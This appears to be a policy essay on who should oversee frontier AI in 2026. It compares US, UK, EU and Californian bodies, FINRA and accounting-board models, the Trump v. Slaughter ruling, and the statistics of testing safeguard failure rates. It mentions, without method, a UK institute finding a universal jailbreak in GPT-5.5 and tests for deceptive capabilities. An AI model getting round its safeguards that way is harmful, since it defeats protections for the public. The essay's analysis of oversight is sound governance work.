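The US government's testing centre, part of the Commerce Department, is on its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September, Trump ordered agencies to write "superintelligence" instead of "AI", as Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

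CAISI has no permanent head. In April a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to put three senior officials under the head of the White House science office and the national cyber director.

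Being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, as some supporters hope. But as long as it publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether anyone has softened its findings.

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to a government department whose minister answers to Parliament. It can't block a release or require a company to hand over a model, so it depends on companies to give it access. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes how the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (one method that defeats a model's safeguards against many kinds of request) and published the result. The New York Bureau of Municipal Research influenced city departments in the same way, mainly through publicity.

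The European Union's AI Office has more legal power. It is part of the European Commission, which since August 2026 has been able to fine the developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and to require them to restrict or withdraw a model. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the office to a dangerous model, but the Commission chooses the panel's members and decides whether to act. Voters who disagree with a decision have indirect recourse through the European Parliament, which can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote but cannot dismiss the official who made the decision. Companies have more direct recourse because they can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

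California's law on frontier models makes the largest developers report serious incidents within 15 days. In September the state took the further step of registering outside auditors. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, asks what they would inspect against, because there is no common written standard for what a safe developer must do. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom that would go further and let the state order a dangerous model shut down. Under Newsom's plan, licensed auditors would monitor the largest companies continuously.

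### New bodies proposed in 2026

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body modelled on FINRA, the organisation that regulates brokerage firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* summarises the plan. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. In that version the body would report to a Treasury official.

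Members of Congress have made other proposals. Senate Republican leader John Thune wants an office that could block a model's release. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to pause development until a new cabinet agency is in place. A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check each model before a company released it or used it widely within its own business. Senator Mark Kelly would give federal agencies and the national laboratories six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

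Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning their own body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. None of these proposals has a full charter yet, so some answers below are based on the kind of institution each would copy.

| | Who appoints its leaders | Who can dismiss them | Who sets acceptable risk | Who pays | What it publishes | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City manager | Elected council | Council majority | Council | Taxpayers | Budgets and reports to the council | Council |
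| CAISSI (US) | Commerce Department | Commerce Secretary or president | Companies | Taxpayers | Nothing at present | No binding decisions to overrule |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Government department | Government department | Companies | Taxpayers | Some test results | No binding decisions to overrule |
| AI Office (EU) | European Commission | European Commission | Companies, under EU law | Taxpayers | Guidance, but not companies' full reports | Commission and EU courts |
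| California's law and auditors | Voters elect the attorney general, who enforces the law | Voters | Companies | Taxpayers, for enforcement | Companies' safety frameworks | State courts and legislature |
| Hassabis's body | A board, as at FINRA | The board or a federal supervisor | Undecided | Mostly industry | Undecided for secret findings | A federal supervisor |
| Treasury version | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Industry, as at FINRA | Undecided | A Treasury official |
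| Thune's office | President | President | Congress or the office | Taxpayers | Undecided | President and courts |
| Sanders's agency | President, with the Senate's consent | President | Congress, then the agency | Taxpayers | Undecided | President and courts |
| Companies' own authority | The companies | Undecided | The authority or its members | The companies | Undecided | No public body |

The city-manager plan is the only arrangement discussed here in which one elected body hires the expert, sets the goal and can reverse the expert's decisions. No AI body now operating applies a risk limit chosen by elected representatives. The European and Californian laws come closest, but they mainly require companies to set their own limits and keep to them.

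A body can also be more accountable in one way and less in another. An elected president can control CAISI more easily than Parliament can control the British institute, but the British public learns more about its institute's work. Voters need that information to use their control over officials.

### How FINRA answers to the government

FINRA is a private, non-profit self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, which pay for it through fees. Federal law requires almost any firm that sells securities to the public to belong, so a firm that is expelled loses most of its business.

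The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA's rulemaking and discipline. If FINRA wants to limit how brokers sell a risky investment, it sends the proposed rule to the SEC, which publishes it for comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules. If FINRA later fines a broker for breaking the rule, the broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, finding that a private body probably can't hold that much government power unsupervised.

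Even this arrangement has a weakness in its funding. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes Hassabis as writing that money for an AI body would "likely mostly come from industry", because testing needs expensive staff and a great deal of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. To guard against capture, FINRA gives public members a majority on its board, but those members can acquire conflicts of interest too.

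The Council's article suggests that companies could pay for shared testing equipment while neutral funders pay for the work of defining "safe". This is a good idea because a company gains less influence by buying computers for the testers than by paying the people who decide what counts as passing.

A supervisor also has to understand what it supervises. The SEC's staff know securities, but they would depend on an AI body's own experts to tell them whether a test for biological weapons was sound. Michigan's governor had the same problem during the Flint water crisis. He had full power to overrule the agency that was mistaken about the water, but he relied on that agency alone for information.

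### The companies' own authority and the White House accord

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight for their standards authority, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, and the companies went ahead without federal oversight. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors. The companies have not said how the authority would enforce these standards.

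The authority has no equivalent of the SEC, so each step in the brokerage example changes. No public agency has to publish the authority's rules for comment or approve them. A developer that dislikes a rule can leave and keep releasing models, because no law requires it to be a member. A small competitor that thinks the standards favour the largest companies has no public body to appeal to. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez has a commercial reason to object, but the SEC must consider this kind of complaint when it reviews a FINRA rule. Austin concludes that the companies have copied FINRA without the public oversight that makes it work.

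The authority would be a poor substitute for regulation, but it could still provide useful information. If three companies agreed on one test for biological weapons, their results would be comparable, and outsiders could see which company had lowered its standards.

Competitors who agree to delay their products also risk breaking antitrust law. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of the leading companies signed at a meeting with Trump on 29 September 2026, seems to offer them some protection. It is voluntary and "morally binding", and it approves regular meetings between the companies to set safety standards. But it creates no body to supervise the companies, and by November the administration hadn't said how it would check that they kept their promises.

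The protection is also uncertain. Earlier that month, Trump had threatened the companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. The morning after the signing, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), announced that the agency was investigating several of the companies that had signed. Days later Trump appointed Ferguson, who had attended the ceremony, to a White House task force on AI. Austin argues that the administration can now approve the cooperation it likes and use antitrust law to threaten companies over any other cooperation. Nothing proves that the administration planned this, but a company considering a joint delay would have to allow for the possibility.

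Until that summer, the law had promised the FTC's commissioners some independence from the president.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The FTC has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and Congress allowed the president to remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service didn't fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limit on removal was unconstitutional.

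The Court had upheld the same limit in 1935, in a case about William Humphrey, a commissioner whom President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed. It reasoned that the FTC helped Congress and the courts and held no executive power. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority in 2026, found that view indefensible. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. Roberts counted all of this as executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it.

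Roberts's democratic argument resembles Childs's case for the short ballot. If power belongs to one visible official, people know whom to blame "and whom to fire". Roberts's argument has the same weakness, because a voter must judge everything the president's agencies do with a single vote.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result and traced independent agencies back to Wilson and Goodnow, scholars who wanted to keep party politics out of administration. Gorsuch makes Wilson sound more hostile to the public than the 1887 essay was, since Wilson also wanted public opinion to guide policy. But Humphrey is a good example for Gorsuch to use, because the law protected the job of a politician rather than a neutral expert. Humphrey was a former congressman, chosen largely for party loyalty, with ties to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated.

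Gorsuch also warned that presidents can now direct these agencies, which Congress gave great power partly because it thought presidents couldn't direct them. A company that displeased the White House might escape one agency and then face another.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the ruling also weakens rules it leaves in place. A law may require an agency to have members from both parties, but a president can now dismiss all the members from the opposing party. Sotomayor named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as one of the agencies likely to lose their independence.

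### What independence remains for federal experts

Any federal agency that could block an AI release probably now answers to the White House. Gadinis writes that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve does, but that is a little too broad. The Court protected the Federal Reserve's governors in a separate case on the same day because of a history that goes back to the country's first national banks, and a new AI agency has no such history.

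The ruling leaves more room for experts who only investigate and report. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own work, as long as they hold no executive power. Congress could therefore probably set up a testing institute, protect its director from dismissal, and have it report to Congress on each frontier model. The institute couldn't block a release, and it might not be able to force a company to hand over a model, since the Court treats enforcing a law against private parties as executive power. Congress could itself demand the model, or it could require access by law and leave enforcement to the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

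Congress can also control how an agency acts. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several methods, including requiring a minimum number of members for any decision and requiring more than a simple majority. Whether these would protect an AI board depends on what happens when it can't act. Suppose a board has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to decide anything. If the president dismisses the two members from the other party, the remaining three can't act.

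If the law forbids any release without the board's approval, the two dismissals keep new models off the market until the Senate confirms replacements. Companies will press the president to appoint them, which gives the president a reason to keep the board working. If companies can release anything the board hasn't blocked, a president who opposes the reviews can end them with the same two dismissals.

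A city manager whom the council can dismiss at any time has no more job security than these officials. But several council members have to agree to the dismissal, and some on the council may represent residents whom the majority would rather ignore. A president can act alone to dismiss an expert, without giving a public reason.

### The accounting boards as a model

Gadinis concludes that the rules for AI should come from outside the government. Large developers already have safety frameworks, review committees and reports on each model. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. But the companies have no written standard that someone else controls, and no independent auditors to check that each company has followed it.

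The model is international accounting. In 1973 professional accounting bodies set up a committee in London to write common standards, and for about 25 years it was, in Gadinis's word, a "club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 it was replaced by a board whose full-time members gave up their links to firms and were paid by a separate foundation. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require those standards. The United States has its own board with a similar design, and federal law makes public companies pay a levy to fund it, so no company can punish the board by withholding money.

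This would protect an AI standard from sudden political pressure better than a federal agency could. It could also work across borders, which matters because foreign governments might not trust a body that reports to the US Treasury.

But it would put the decision further from voters. They elect politicians, who appoint regulators, who can veto members of a board that writes the rules. A voter who thought the board accepted too much risk would have nobody to dismiss. A company's accounts also help investors decide whether to risk their own money, whereas an AI standard would determine how much danger falls on people who never bought the product.

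Private boards also face political pressure. In 1993 the American accounting board proposed requiring companies to count employee stock options as an expense. Companies protested, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88–9 against the idea. The board backed down and didn't require the change until 2004, after the Enron scandal. Supporters of democratic control might welcome elected politicians correcting experts, but in this case the politicians acted for companies that wanted to report higher profits.

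Accounting is a good model for the parts of AI safety that resemble measurement, such as deciding how to run a test, what to record and who may check it. Gadinis's proposal is much weaker as a way to choose how much risk the public should bear.

### Dividing the work between elected bodies and specialists

One way to combine these designs is to have a legislature set the acceptable risk and specialists test each AI model against it, a division of labour suggested by the formal models. The specialists would publish a verdict, which an elected body could overrule only if it published its reasons. A federal testing institute that only reported its findings might keep its independence under *Trump v. Slaughter*.

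Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives a reason to prefer this to an expert council with broader powers. In Finke's scenario, countries that have agreed to limit AI development ask a council when it is safe to relax the limits. Governments might accept the council's science and still reject its answer, because they care more about unemployment than about losing control of AI, or because they are more or less cautious than the council. One alternative is to ask the council narrower technical questions.

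Some American proposals give agencies decisions that elected officials should make. Kelly's plan, for example, would have agencies define both the hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The engineers and biologists in those agencies can assess what a model can do, but choosing the safeguards also means choosing how much danger remains. Congress could improve the plan by asking the agencies for several sets of safeguards and voting to choose one.

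Overruling the specialists is also harder in Washington than in a city with a manager. A council can reverse its manager by a simple majority. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down laws that let Congress cancel agencies' decisions without passing a new law, so Congress now normally needs both houses and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto. The elected official who overruled the testers would therefore usually be the president. Congress should require a department head to issue the decision to overrule them and the reasons for it, because courts can review an agency's reasoning much more easily than a president's.

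### Speed

A 30-day review leaves almost no time for Congress to pass a law, so Congress would have to set its limits beforehand, and the president or a department head would make the urgent decisions. An order to halt a release could take effect at once, with reasons to follow within days, because the company can still release the model later. An order to release a model that had failed its tests should wait until the public has seen the reasons, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

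Agencies may also be too slow to write the standards. Kornbluh suggests rules that take effect automatically when an agency misses its deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it banned dumping untreated waste on land unless the Environmental Protection Agency had set treatment standards by certain dates. For AI, the law could forbid the release of models above a stated capability until the standards were ready. Companies would then want the agency to finish, but they could fairly complain if Congress gave it too little money to do so. CAISSI has $10 million a year, while the government spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

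### Classified findings

The Council on Foreign Relations points out that tests of frontier models will soon produce national security secrets, which no FINRA inspection has ever done. A body with early access to every leading company's models would also be a prime target for foreign spies. If the government classified the body's findings, its specialists could report that a model had failed, but the public couldn't judge whether an official was right to overrule them.

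Much of the verdict could still be public. Britain's institute told people that it had found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, and an American body could publish the limit, the result and how confident it was. Members of Congress from both parties who were cleared to read the rest could say whether the published reasons matched the secret ones. This would give the public less control than open debate, because voters would have to trust those members. It would also work badly if both parties had the same reason to keep quiet, such as fear of falling behind China.

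### Unsettled measurement

A limit is useful only if someone can test whether a model meets it. Suppose Congress decided that a model's safeguards may fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Testers make 300 attempts, and the safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 100, but 1 in 100 is still a hundred times the limit. To be equally confident that the model met the limit, they would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and the real failure rate could still be higher if attackers used methods that the testers hadn't tried.

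After 300 attempts, the company can't show that its model meets the limit, and the government can't show that it doesn't. The result therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The company must wait if it has to prove that the model is safe, but it can go ahead if the government has to prove that the model is dangerous. Moving the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would not change the result in this example. Elected representatives should decide who has the burden of proof, because the specialists can't settle that by testing.

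Legislatures also need to decide which harms the specialists look for. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that the public won't trust a body that tests only for what companies and security agencies fear, while nobody examines effects on jobs or privacy. A legislature could add those subjects, but specialists agree even less on how to measure them.

A test result can also go out of date, because companies change their models after release. If every change required a new 30-day review, a company might have to leave a known flaw in place for a month while it waited for approval. Without any further review, a company could pass the test with one model and then sell a different one. Congress could tell the specialists to retest after any important change, but the specialists would then decide which changes were important, and therefore how much risk from untested changes the public would bear.
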